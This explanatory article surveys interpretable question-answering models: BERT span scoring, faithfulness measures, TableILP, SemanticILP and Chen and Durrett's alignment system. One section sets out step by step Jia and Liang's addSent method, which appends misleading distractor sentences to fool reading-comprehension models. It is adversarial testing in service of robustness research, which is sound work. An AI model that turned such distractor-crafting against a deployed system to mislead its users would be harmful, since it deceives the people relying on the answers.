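# Question-answering models that show which parts of the input produced an answer, and how they compare with explanations made afterwards

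## Question answering from a passage, and what counts as an explanation

Question answering is a branch of natural language processing that deals with programs that answer questions asked in ordinary language. Most of these programs are now neural networks, which compute answers using millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read directly. People who rely on the answers often want to know which words in the input produced them, and researchers have tried two ways of showing this. Some design the model to compute its answer using quantities a person can inspect, such as a score for how well each part of a question matches a part of a text. Others leave the model unchanged and apply a separate technique afterwards.

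Much of the work on both approaches uses reading comprehension, in which a program answers a question from a passage it is given. The standard dataset is *SQuAD*. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying online workers to write questions about 536 Wikipedia articles, and collected 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every answer is a span, meaning a continuous stretch of text from the passage. For example, one passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity", so the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

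Because answers are spans, a program can mark them automatically. The usual mark is F1, which measures word overlap after dropping punctuation and articles. Take two phrases that Rajpurkar and colleagues give as a typical case of human disagreement, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", and treat the shorter as the prediction and the longer as the correct answer. Without "the", the prediction has two words, the correct answer has four, and they share two. Precision (the share of predicted words that are right) is 2/2 = 1. Recall (the share of correct words that the prediction contains) is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

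$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.667$$

or 66.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Where a question has several accepted answers the best match counts, and a model's score is the average over all questions.

### How an encoder picks a span

An encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the encoder that many later question-answering systems use. It splits the question and the passage into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into one sequence. The sequence then goes through several layers, twelve in the smaller version, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from the vectors of all the others. The last layer outputs one vector $T_i$ for each token $i$.

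To adapt BERT to SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues added only two new vectors, a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$, and trained these together with the rest of the network. The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) scores token $i$ as a possible first word of the answer. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

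The program scores each token as a possible end of the answer in the same way, using $E$. A span from token $i$ to token $j$ has the score $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the program returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. For the precipitation question, a good model puts both the start and the end on "gravity".

Anyone can print these probabilities to see which other spans came close, but they show little else. The vector at the position of "gravity" already mixes information from the whole question and passage before the model applies $S$ and $E$, and the output doesn't separate the contribution of "causes" from that of "fall" or "under".

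A combination of seven BERT models still reached 93.2 F1 on the SQuAD test set, above the human score of 91.2 listed on the public leaderboard.

### Why high scores did not settle the matter

A year before BERT, Jia and Liang (2017) gave reasons to distrust such scores in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They suspected that models were matching words between question and passage and relying little on meaning. In one example, a leading model of the time was given a passage about quarterbacks and correctly named John Elway as the one who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, the model answered Jeff Dean instead.

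Their main procedure, addSent, builds such sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question so that it is about something else. Nouns and adjectives give way to antonyms, and names and numbers to similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
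3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have online workers repair the grammar, and have others throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

This can leave several usable sentences for one question. AddSent adds each one in turn to the end of the passage, runs the model under test, and keeps the sentence that produces the worst answer. None of the added sentences changes the correct answer to the question.

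Adding a sentence to the passage lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from keeping the worst of several attempts, since anyone makes occasional mistakes. When Jia and Liang added one sentence picked at random, people scored 89.2. For the four models they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new mistakes were spans inside the added sentence. The added sentences also affected models less when the question repeated a phrase from the original passage word for word, as one would expect if the models rely on matching wording.

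Training on altered passages helped less than it first appeared to. It raised one model's F1 on addSent from 34.8 to 70.4, but the retrained model scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and moved the extra sentence to the start of the passage. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar names.

BERT did not solve the problem. Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, measured a standard BERT model at 87.8 F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions and 39.2 on addSent. (They counted only passages that had a sentence added, and only questions with a word like "who" or "what", so the 39.2 is not comparable with the 36.4 above.) All of these results describe systems from 2017 to 2020 and don't show how current language models would do. But two models can still have the same F1 and find answers in different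 ways, one of which fails as soon as the wording changes. A user who could see that a model had matched "Super Bowl XXXIII" with "Champ Bowl XXXIV" would easily spot the mistake.

### Built in or added afterwards

In an inherently interpretable model, the quantities offered as an explanation are part of the model's own computation. Chen and Durrett's system, for example, matches parts of the question to parts of the passage and scores an answer by adding up the scores of the matches. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, applied to a model that was not built to supply one. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are well-known procedures of this kind, and each gives every input token a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output.

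Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation should not be assumed true just because it is built into the model, and that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a network weights some tokens more heavily than others when it combines their vectors. Several researchers treated these weights as explanations because they are part of the computation and easy to display, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the output.

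The testing should establish whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, that is, convincing to people, and the reverse is also true. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model answers "gravity" because it has learned to pick the noun that follows a word resembling the question's verb, here "falls" for "fall". A second program, trained on explanations that people have written, produces the sentence "The word 'under' introduces the cause of the falling." Most readers would accept this, and it is roughly how a person would reason. But it doesn't describe what the model did, so readers couldn't tell from it that the model will fail on the next passage where some other noun follows the verb.

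Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more extreme case, also fictional. A system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users quickly learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though none of the highlights reflect what the model used. An explanation can therefore be useful but unfaithful. Unfaithfulness matters most when someone has to rely on the stated reasons. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the model arrived at it.

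On their view, asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because people do not know how the model works. If they did, they would not need the explanation. There is some evidence that people guess poorly at what models rely on. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, studied a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the words people mentioned when explaining the correct label and a model's mistake with the words eight models were sensitive to. The best correlation, after subtracting a chance baseline, was 0.21, and more accurate models did not match people's expectations more closely. These results call for some caution because the study measured the models' sensitivity with integrated gradients, which is itself a post-hoc technique.

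Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is faithful without exception. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will disagree on some input. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is.

### Three measures

Two such measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that return a rationale, meaning a part of the input selected as the evidence for an answer. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its answer $j$ on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

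$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with the rationale deleted. Sufficiency tests whether the evidence alone gives the same answer. It is a drop in probability, so despite its name a low value is good. Comprehensiveness tests whether removing the evidence changes the answer, and here a high value is good. The answer $j$ stays fixed in both formulas, even if the model would now prefer a different one.

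In a true-or-false version of the precipitation example, the model judges whether "gravity" is the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" Suppose it gives "true" a probability of 0.90 on the full passage. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Rationale | Probability from rationale alone | Probability without rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
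| The sentence containing "falls under gravity" | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| The sentence defining "showers" | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The first rationale does well on both measures and the second does badly on both, but a rationale can also do well on only one. If the passage mentioned gravity in two sentences, a rationale containing just one of them might be sufficient, keeping the probability at 0.85, but it would not be comprehensive, because deleting that sentence would hardly lower the probability.

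The true-or-false form avoids a problem with answers that are spans of the passage. Deleting the sentence that contains the span makes it impossible to select, so its probability drops to zero whatever the model relied on. More broadly, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently, which is doubtful in a network that mixes every token with every other. DeYoung and colleagues themselves say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and a later survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still questions whether the measures agree with one another.

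Even so, these measures pick up differences that human judgement misses. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues used several methods to score how important each token was to one model. Attention weights agreed best with the evidence people had marked, but they scored 0.036 for comprehensiveness, barely above the 0.029 of a random ordering, while LIME scored 0.213.

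The third measure is simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In a forward test, people study examples with explanations, then predict the model's output on new inputs. In a counterfactual test, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict what the model will do when the input changes slightly. The test items must differ from the explained examples, because many explanations give the output away. Half of the test items should be cases the model gets wrong, because otherwise people can score well just by knowing the right answer.

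Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods under those controls. None of the five reliably improved people's predictions overall on movie reviews, the only text in the study. People's ratings of the explanations also did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

Studies with people are expensive, and some researchers use a language model to make the predictions instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a flaw in this method. On several text-classification datasets, the language model scored above 0.7 without any explanations or examples of the other model's behaviour, whereas always predicting the correct label would score 0.5. It seems mostly to solve the task itself and give its own answer as the prediction.

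### What to ask of a system

Four questions apply to any question-answering system that comes with an explanation. The first is what the reader sees, such as matched phrases, a selected sentence or a score for each token. The second is which step stays opaque. Chen and Durrett's sum of match scores can be inspected, for instance, but BERT produces each score. The third is what the system's design guarantees and what rests on experiments that could have turned out differently. The fourth is how much the explanation reduces accuracy or coverage, the share of questions the system attempts. Accuracy and coverage should be read together, because a system can look more accurate by declining the harder questions.

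## Answers found by integer programming over a graph of matched phrases

The program TableILP answers multiple-choice science questions by connecting the words of the question to one of the answers through facts stored in tables. Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge*, designed it for questions that require combining several facts. One of their examples, from a New York State science exam for fourth-graders, is "In New York State, the longest period of daylight occurs during which month?", with the options June, March, December and September. Even if no document states the answer, it follows from three facts: New York is in the northern hemisphere, the longest day falls on the summer solstice, and the northern summer solstice is in June.

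### Tables, matches and support graphs

Each table row holds one fact, with a short phrase in each cell. For example, a table with columns for hemisphere, orbital event and month contains the row "North, Summer Solstice, June". The researchers chose the columns using the syllabus, study guides and practice questions, and filled in the rows partly by hand and partly with extraction software. They built 65 tables this way, with about 5,000 rows. Four more tables hold about 2,600 simple subject-verb-object facts that a program extracted from science texts.

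For each question, TableILP picks the seven tables that share the most informative words with it, and 20 rows from each. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the question's words or phrases, the answer options, the table cells and the column headers. An edge joins two nodes that may mean the same thing, such as a question word and a cell, or cells in two different tables.

Every edge $e$ has a match score $w(e)$ between 0 and 1. Most scores come from WordNet, a database that records which words are synonyms and which are more general than others. To compare two phrases, the program finds the best pairing of their words, scores each pair using these relations and the frequency of the relevant word sense, and takes a weighted sum. The score depends on direction because one word can be more general than the other, as "animal" is more general than "dog". For cells in two different tables, the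 program uses the higher of the scores in the two directions. For column headers, the researchers set the score to 0 or 1 by hand, depending on whether joining the two columns makes sense.

A support graph is a connected part of this large graph that contains exactly one answer option, at least one part of the question and at least one table cell. Cells in the same row count as connected. In the daylight example, "New York State" leads through the United States to the northern hemisphere, "longest period of daylight" leads to the summer solstice, and both paths meet in the row that contains "June".

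### Choosing the best graph

Many support graphs are possible for each question. TableILP chooses among them with integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best set of whole-number choices when the score is a weighted sum and the rules are linear inequalities. Here every choice is 0 or 1. A variable $x$ is 1 if a node, row or table is in the graph, and a variable $y$ is 1 if a match is in it. The main terms of the score are:

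$$\sum_e w(e)\,y(e) + 0.3\sum_\ell x(q_\ell) - \sum_{i,j} x(r_{ij}) + \dots$$

The first sum adds the scores of the matches between the tables and the question or answer. The next adds 0.3 for each part of the question, $q_\ell$, that the graph uses. The last subtracts 1 for each row, $r_{ij}$ (row $j$ of table $i$), that the graph uses, to discourage irrelevant rows. The dots stand for further terms, such as bonuses for columns.

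About 50 types of constraint limit which graphs are allowed. Four of them are:

| Rule | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Choose exactly one answer option $a_m$ | $\sum_m x(a_m) = 1$ |
| Use at most four rows of any one table | $\sum_j x(r_{ij}) \le 4$ |
| Match each part of the question to at most two cells or headers $t$ | $\sum_t y(t, q_\ell) \le 2$ |
| If two rows of a table are used, use the same columns in both | $x(r_{ij}) + x(r_{ij'}) + x(t_{ijk}) - x(t_{ij'k}) \le 2$ |

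In the last rule, $t_{ijk}$ is the cell in row $j$ and column $k$ of table $i$. If the graph uses both rows and the cell from the first row, the first three terms add up to 3, so the fourth variable must also be 1. This helps with questions like "Sleet, rain, snow, and hail are forms of", where four rows of a weather table each match one of the words and all have "precipitation" in the other column.

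An open-source optimisation program called SCIP finds the highest-scoring graph, and TableILP returns the answer option in that graph. This takes about four seconds per question.

### A worked question

Another exam question asks, "What is one way to change water from a liquid to a solid?" Two of the options are to decrease the temperature and to increase it. The relevant table has these rows:

| Change | Initial state | Final state |
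|---|---|---|
| decrease temperature | liquid | solid |
| increase temperature | solid | liquid |

The words "liquid" and "solid" match cells in both rows, and the first cell of each row matches an answer option. If every match scores 1 and we leave out the terms that are the same for both rows, the first row gets 3 for its three matches, plus 0.6 for using two parts of the question, minus 1 for the row, for a total of 2.6. The second row also gets 2.6, so the word matches alone cannot separate the two answers.

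To break such ties, the researchers labelled some pairs of columns with the relation between them and listed phrases that express it. The pattern "X to a Y" expresses the relation between the initial and final states, and it matches "liquid to a solid" in the question. In the paper's list of constants, a matching relation has the value 0.2 and a missing one −5. The first row's score therefore rises to 2.8, while the score for the same matches in the second row falls to −2.4, and TableILP answers "decrease the temperature".

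### How well TableILP did

Khashabi and colleagues tested the program on 129 questions from six years of the New York exam, leaving out questions with diagrams. A tie that included the correct answer earned partial credit.

| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Earlier reasoning system using probabilistic logical rules | 47.5 |
| Text search over the same tables, written as sentences | 51.2 |
| Text search over a large collection of sentences | 58.5 |
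| Word co-occurrence in web text | 60.7 |
| TableILP | 61.5 |
| TableILP combined with text search and co-occurrence | 69.0 |

With so few questions, a difference has to reach about 9 points to be significant at the 95% level. TableILP clearly beat the earlier reasoning system, and it made better use of the tables than text search did. Its lead over the two methods with access to far more text is too small to be significant, but it tended to get different questions right. Of the 50 questions that the co-occurrence method got wrong, TableILP got 27 right.

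When parts of the system were removed or replaced, the score fell to 51.0 with graphs limited to one row, 50.5 with simple word overlap instead of the WordNet scores, and 52.3 without the automatically extracted facts. Removing the relation labels lowered it to 55.6, a drop within the margin of error. The chosen graphs used an average of 2.3 rows but only 1.3 tables, so long chains like the one in the daylight example were unusual.

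The researchers also searched the web for each question and replaced its three wrong options with words that were common in the results. In the daylight question, the wrong options became "eastern", "history" and "years", alongside the correct answer, June. All the programs did worse on the changed questions, though people would find them easier. TableILP fell by 10.5 points from 85.0, text search by 13.8 from 70.7, and the co-occurrence method by 24.4 from 73.6. This test used the 108 development questions, which had also guided the design of the tables. That probably explains much of the gap between TableILP's original 85.0 here and its 61.5 on the unseen questions.

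### From tables to ordinary text

A system that relies on tables can only use facts that someone has put into them. In a follow-up system called SemanticILP, Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2018), in *Question Answering as Global Reasoning over Semantic Abstractions*, replaced the tables with ordinary text. If a question comes without a passage, the program makes one from eight sentences found by text search. Existing language-processing tools then analyse the text in several ways:

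- A shallow parse divides each sentence into short phrases.
- Verb-role labelling finds each verb and its arguments, such as who bought something and what they bought.
- Coreference finds expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Chelsea" and "the team".
- Similar tools label the relations expressed by prepositions and commas.

In one example, the question is whom the football club Chelsea purchased this season. In the passage, another club, PSG, "purchased Neymar this season", and a later sentence reads, "Morata, the recent acquisition by Chelsea, will start for the team tomorrow." BiDAF, a neural reading-comprehension model from 2016, answers Neymar, probably because his name appears near words from the question. In SemanticILP's graph, the comma analysis links Morata to "the recent acquisition", the preposition analysis links the acquisition to Chelsea, and a similarity score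 links "acquisition" to "purchase".

As before, the program looks for the highest-scoring connected graph that contains one answer. Some rules strictly limit which parts of an analysis the graph can use. For example, if it uses a verb or preposition analysis, it must include either two arguments or the central word and one argument, and if it uses a coreference group, it must include at least two of the group's expressions. Other rules are preferences, and the program subtracts a fixed penalty from a graph's score when it breaks one, for instance by using too many sentences.

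The version the researchers tested runs five smaller solvers instead of putting all the analyses into one graph. Each solver uses its own combination of analyses, and the system adds up their confidence scores for each answer using weights learned from training questions. The table shows how the score changed when the researchers removed each solver and retrained the weights.

| Analyses of the passage | Change on eighth-grade science (points) | Change on biology passages (points) |
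|---|---|---|
| Words, shallow parse and grammatical links | −3.1 | −1.8 |
| Verb roles | −2.0 | −4.6 |
| Verb roles and coreference | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Comma relations | −3.1 | −1.8 |
| Preposition relations | −0.1 | −5.1 |

The solver in the first row is the least restricted, because it matches individual question words to phrases in the passage. The others also use the verb roles in the question, so more of the question's structure has to match the text. They answer fewer questions but work better on long passages. The biology test has only 109 questions, so even the largest change there is five or six questions. None of the five combinations includes both commas and prepositions, so the Chelsea graph seems to illustrate the general design rather than the output of any one solver.

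| Test set | Questions | Best other system (%) | SemanticILP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York exams, fourth grade | 129 | 61.4 | 67.6 |
| Larger fourth-grade set | 339 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| New York exams, eighth grade | 144 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Larger eighth-grade set | 282 | 52.8 | 55.9 |
| Biology passages (ProcessBank) | 109 | 68.1 | 67.9 |

The other systems included text search, BiDAF with and without extra training on these questions, and a program that reasons over automatically extracted facts. The best system on the biology passages was trained on detailed human annotations of biological events, which SemanticILP did not need. SemanticILP scored highest on all four science sets, but none of its leads is large for tests of this size, and the larger sets are expanded versions of the smaller ones. The paper does not repeat the experiment with altered answer options.

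### What a reader can check

With TableILP, a reader can see which facts the program used, which words it matched to them and how much each match added to the score. The reader can then judge whether each fact is true and each match makes sense. The program solves the problem again with the winning answer switched off to check for ties. This also gives the runner-up and its score, which helps because the winning graph alone doesn't explain why the other answers lost.

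The graph is faithful in the sense that the program selects its answer by comparing the scores of such graphs. It leaves out the rows the program discarded before building the graph. SemanticILP is harder to follow because up to five graphs contribute to the answer, and no single graph has to account for the answer.

A graph should also help people predict what happens when the question changes. If "New York" becomes "New Zealand", a reader can see which facts should change and that the answer should be December. Khashabi and colleagues aim for this kind of robustness, but their experiment changed only the answer options.

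Neither paper measures how often a correct answer came with sound reasoning. Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *A Differentiable Integer Linear Programming Solver for Explanation-Based Natural Language Inference*, did so for related systems, using science questions for which people had marked the facts that explain the answer. One of these systems, *ExplanationLP* (2020), also selects facts by integer programming. It answered 62.6% of the test questions correctly, but its top-ranked fact was among the marked ones for only 52.0% of a separate set of questions. An accurate record of how a program reached its answer can still contain facts that don't support that answer.

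### Where the approach falls short

The researchers set TableILP's weights and limits by hand. A match between cells in different tables needs a score of at least 0.6 to count, but the paper does not explain why 0.6 is better than 0.5 or report how often a small change would alter the answer. The published numbers are also hard to interpret, because one list gives a bonus of 1 for using a table and another gives a penalty of 3, with no explanation of how they combine.

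SemanticILP also depends on the tools that analyse the text. In one wrong answer, the verb-role tool treated "eating" as a verb with "breathing" as its subject, and the solver built its graph on that mistake. The error is easy to spot in the graph, but a reader can't see why the tool made it.

Some questions have no suitable graph, most often because a fact is missing. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018) introduced *ARC*, a larger collection of school science questions. TableILP scored 36.2% on the easier questions, compared with 25.0% for guessing and 62.6% for text search. The paper notes that TableILP's tables cover too little knowledge. TableILP scored 27.0% on the harder questions, but no system did significantly better than guessing on those.

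Other questions need more than phrase matching. One *ARC* question is "Which item below is not made from a material grown in nature?", and the options include a cotton shirt and a plastic spoon. TableILP scores answers higher for matches and has no rule for "not", so a fact linking cotton to nature would count in favour of the wrong answer. A question about the colours of crossbred flowers needs a calculation, which the graph cannot do.

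### Learning the matches

In *Learning Answer-Entailing Structures for Machine Comprehension*, Sachan, Dubey and colleagues (2015) learned the weights from questions and correct answers instead of setting them by hand. Their model combines the question and a possible answer into a statement, then matches its words to one or more sentences of a story. No one has to mark the right matches in advance. On a test based on short fictional stories, the model answered 67.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.9% for the best previously published result. It did poorly on counting and needed a special rule for "not" that picks the lowest-scoring answer.

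Thayaparan and colleagues kept the integer program but trained an encoder to supply some of the match scores. A small change in a score usually leaves the chosen graph unchanged, which gives the training procedure no signal for adjusting the encoder. Their system therefore solves each problem twice, once with the current scores and once with scores shifted in the direction the training error indicates, and learns from the difference between the two graphs. It answered 73.5% of the test questions correctly, about 11 points more than *ExplanationLP*, and its top-ranked fact was among the marked ones 63.2% of the time. Readers can still see the selected facts, but part of each score now comes from a network, which they cannot inspect as easily as they can look up two words in WordNet.

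## Answers found by aligning parts of the question with parts of the passage

Chen and Durrett's system answers a question by pairing each part of it with a part of the passage. A complete set of pairs is called an alignment. The idea is that a passage should support everything in the question, so if one part has no good match, the answer is probably wrong. The system scores each pair, adds up the scores, and looks for the answer in the sentence where the highest-scoring alignment places the question phrase, such as "who" or "what day".

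SemanticILP also links phrases in a question to phrases in a passage, but it relies mostly on ready-made language tools and has strict rules about which links it allows. Chen and Durrett trained BERT to score the links. The better scores let them loosen the rules, so their system can attempt more questions.

In one of their examples, the question is what day Super Bowl 50 was played on. The passage describes Super Bowl 50 as an American football game and later includes the sentence "The game was played on February 7, 2016". It also contains a distractor, a misleading sentence of the kind Jia and Liang added to SQuAD passages, which gives August 18, 1991 as the date of something called the Champ Bowl. A standard BERT model answers August 18, 1991.

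### Turning the texts into graphs

The program first uses semantic role labelling, as SemanticILP does, to split the question and the passage into verbs and their arguments. In the question, the verb is "played" and its arguments are "Super Bowl 50" and "what day". Each of these three becomes a node in a graph, and an edge joins the verb to each argument. The program builds a separate graph for the passage.

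Verb roles link words only within a sentence. To link sentences, the program adds an edge between expressions that a coreference tool has grouped as referring to the same thing. In the example, this joins "Super Bowl 50" in the first sentence to "the game" in the later one. Without that edge, the graph would not connect Super Bowl 50 to February 7.

Some arguments are long and contain another verb. In the first sentence, Super Bowl 50 was a game "to determine the champion" of the league, so the argument of "was" contains "determine", which has its own arguments. The program removes the long argument and joins the two verbs directly, because a node that covers half a sentence could match almost anything.

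### Scoring an alignment

For each node, a small trained layer combines BERT's vectors for its tokens into one, giving some tokens more weight than others. The alignment score of a question node $q$ and a passage node $c$ is the dot product of their vectors:

$$S(q,c) = \mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{c}$$

Every question node gets exactly one partner in the passage, though two question nodes can share a partner. If $a_i$ is the passage node paired with question node $i$, and the question has $m$ nodes, the whole alignment $a$ scores

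$$f(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} S(q_i, c_{a_i})$$

The table compares two alignments for the Super Bowl question. All the scores in it are invented.

| Part of the question | Partner in the correct alignment | Score | Partner in the distractor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| played | played | 9 | played | 10 |
| Super Bowl 50 | Super Bowl 50 | 8 | Champ Bowl | 4 |
| what day | on February 7, 2016 | 6 | on August 18, 1991 | 10 |
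| Total | | 23 | | 24 |

The distractor wins by one point, so the system gives the wrong date, but a reader can see how this happened. The distractor gained 1 point on the verb and 4 on the date, and lost 4 on the name. The score of 4 for pairing the Champ Bowl with Super Bowl 50 stands out, and a person would object to that pair because the two are not the same game. The standard BERT model makes the same mistake but outputs only the probabilities of its start and end positions.

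The system passes the whole sentence containing the phrase paired with "what day" to a second, standard BERT question-answering model, which picks the final answer span. The second model is necessary because the phrase alone may be ambiguous or contain only part of the answer.

### Keeping the matches together

If every part of the question could match anything in the passage, the system could combine the highest-scoring matches from different sentences. In the example, it could pair "Super Bowl 50" with the real Super Bowl 50 for 8 points and take the verb and the date from the distractor for 10 points each. The total would be 28, higher than the score of either alignment in the table, and the answer would be wrong.

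The locality constraint prevents this. Two nodes that are neighbours in the question must have partners at most $k$ steps apart in the passage graph, and Chen and Durrett set $k$ to 3. "Played" and "Super Bowl 50" are neighbours in the question, so their partners must be within three steps of each other. Unless the coreference tool has linked the two events by mistake, no path leads from the real Super Bowl 50 to the verb in the distractor, so the constraint rules out the 28-point combination.

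With $k = 1$, the partners would have to form a connected piece of the passage graph. This would also forbid the correct alignment in the table, because "Super Bowl 50" in the passage is two steps from "played", by way of "the game". With no limit on $k$, the partners could lie anywhere in the same connected part of the graph.

Even with this constraint there are too many alignments to check one by one. A question with five nodes and a passage with sixty would have $60^5$ of them, or about 778 million, before the constraint removed any. Chen and Durrett use beam search, which keeps a limited number of partial alignments at a time, in their case 20:

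1. Score all the pairs and start with the 20 best.
2. For each partial alignment, find the passage nodes that the locality constraint still allows.
3. Extend it with each allowed pair in turn, add the new scores, and keep the best results.
4. Repeat until every question node has a partner.

Beam search computes an exact total for the alignment it chooses, but it may have discarded a partial alignment that would have scored higher once completed. TableILP's solver avoids this problem by finding the highest-scoring graph.

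### Training without marked alignments

SQuAD provides questions and answers but doesn't mark which parts of a question match which parts of the passage. Chen and Durrett built these missing targets, which they call oracle alignments, from the answers and word overlap.

The oracle first pairs the question phrase with the passage node that contains the known answer. Word overlap can't find this pair, because "what day" and "on February 7, 2016" have no words in common. The oracle then runs the same beam search for the remaining nodes, replacing BERT's scores with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two phrases share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Super Bowl 50" has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.25 with "Champ Bowl", since they share one of four distinct words. If a question node shares no words with any passage node, the oracle doesn't assign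 it a partner, and during training the model chooses the one that gives the highest score consistent with the other pairs.

Training has two stages. In the first, BERT learns to predict the partner of each node separately, without any constraints. This makes the second stage faster and improves the result. The second stage trains whole alignments with a structured hinge loss, the standard loss for a model known as a structured support vector machine. For $N$ training questions, where $a_i^*$ is the oracle alignment for question $i$ and $A$ is the set of allowed alignments, the loss is

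$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\Big(0,\ \max_{a \in A}\big[f_i(a) + \mathrm{Ham}(a, a_i^*)\big] - f_i(a_i^*)\Big)$$

$\mathrm{Ham}$ is the Hamming cost, which counts the nodes whose partner differs from the one in the oracle alignment. An alignment with three wrong partners must therefore score at least three points less than the oracle alignment, or training adjusts the model.

If the Super Bowl passage with its distractor were a training example, the distractor alignment would have a total of 24 and three wrong partners, and the correct alignment would have a total of 23. The loss would be 24 + 3 − 23 = 4, and training would adjust the two totals until the correct alignment led by 3. Chen and Durrett actually trained the model only on ordinary SQuAD, which has no such passages, to test how well it would handle distractors and unfamiliar subjects without practice.

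### Repairing an answer or declining to give one

Chen and Durrett examined the alignments for passages with an added distractor sentence and found that most errors involved matching a name in the question with a different name in that sentence. They tried two ways of using this finding.

The first is an entity constraint. If a part of the question contains a named entity (such as a person, place or event), the passage part aligned with it must contain exactly the same entity. In the example, "Super Bowl 50" can no longer align with "Champ Bowl". This removes the distractor alignment, so the 23-point alignment has the highest remaining score and the system answers February 7, 2016. The model doesn't need retraining, because the constraint only removes options from the search.

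However, the rule does nothing for questions without names, and it blocks correct matches when a passage uses a different name for the same thing. The other method takes the highest score of any possible pair for that question and passage, then measures how far each pair in the chosen alignment falls below it. An alignment with one very large gap is suspicious. Gaps are more useful than raw scores because the scale differs between passages, so a score of 8 may be high in one and low in another.

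Chen and Durrett call their measure the worst alignment gap. The paper prints its formula as

$$g = \min_{(q,c) \in a}\big(S_{\max} - S(q,c)\big)$$

but this appears to be a mistake. The minimum picks out the smallest gap, which belongs to the best pair. The name calls for the largest gap, and so does the text, which explains that a wrong alignment should contain at least one pair with a low score. The example also shows that the minimum would not work. The highest score is 10, so the gaps are:

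| Alignment | Gaps for verb, name and date | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Distractor | 0, 6, 0 | 0 | 6 |

A smaller gap should mean more confidence. With the minimum, the distractor would look like the safer answer. With the maximum, a threshold of 5 rejects the distractor and would accept the correct alignment. However, the threshold only makes the system decline to answer, whereas the entity constraint leads it to the correct answer, February 7.

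### Accuracy on ordinary and misleading passages

Chen and Durrett compared their system with a standard BERT model trained on the same questions. Besides SQuAD and addSent, they used addOneSent, Jia and Liang's easier version of addSent with a randomly chosen distractor, and four datasets from other sources. Those four were Natural Questions (questions people typed into a search engine), NewsQA (news articles), BioASQ (biomedical research) and TextbookQA (school science textbooks). The F1 scores below cover only questions that contain a question word and that the verb-role tool could analyse. For addSent and addOneSent, they cover only passages with an added sentence.

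| Test set | BERT | Alignment system | Nodes matched separately | Answer taken from the matched phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.8 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| addSent | 39.2 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| addOneSent | 52.6 | 62.8 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| Natural Questions | 59.4 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 57.8 |
| NewsQA | 48.5 | 48.1 | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| BioASQ | 52.4 | 53.4 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| TextbookQA | 25.3 | 38.4 | 34.6 | 37.5 |

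The alignment system scores 3.3 points lower than BERT on ordinary SQuAD, but 11.3 points higher when addSent's distractors are present. The distractors still lower its own score by 34 points. It also scores much higher than BERT on textbooks. The differences on the other three datasets are small, and on NewsQA it is 0.4 points behind.

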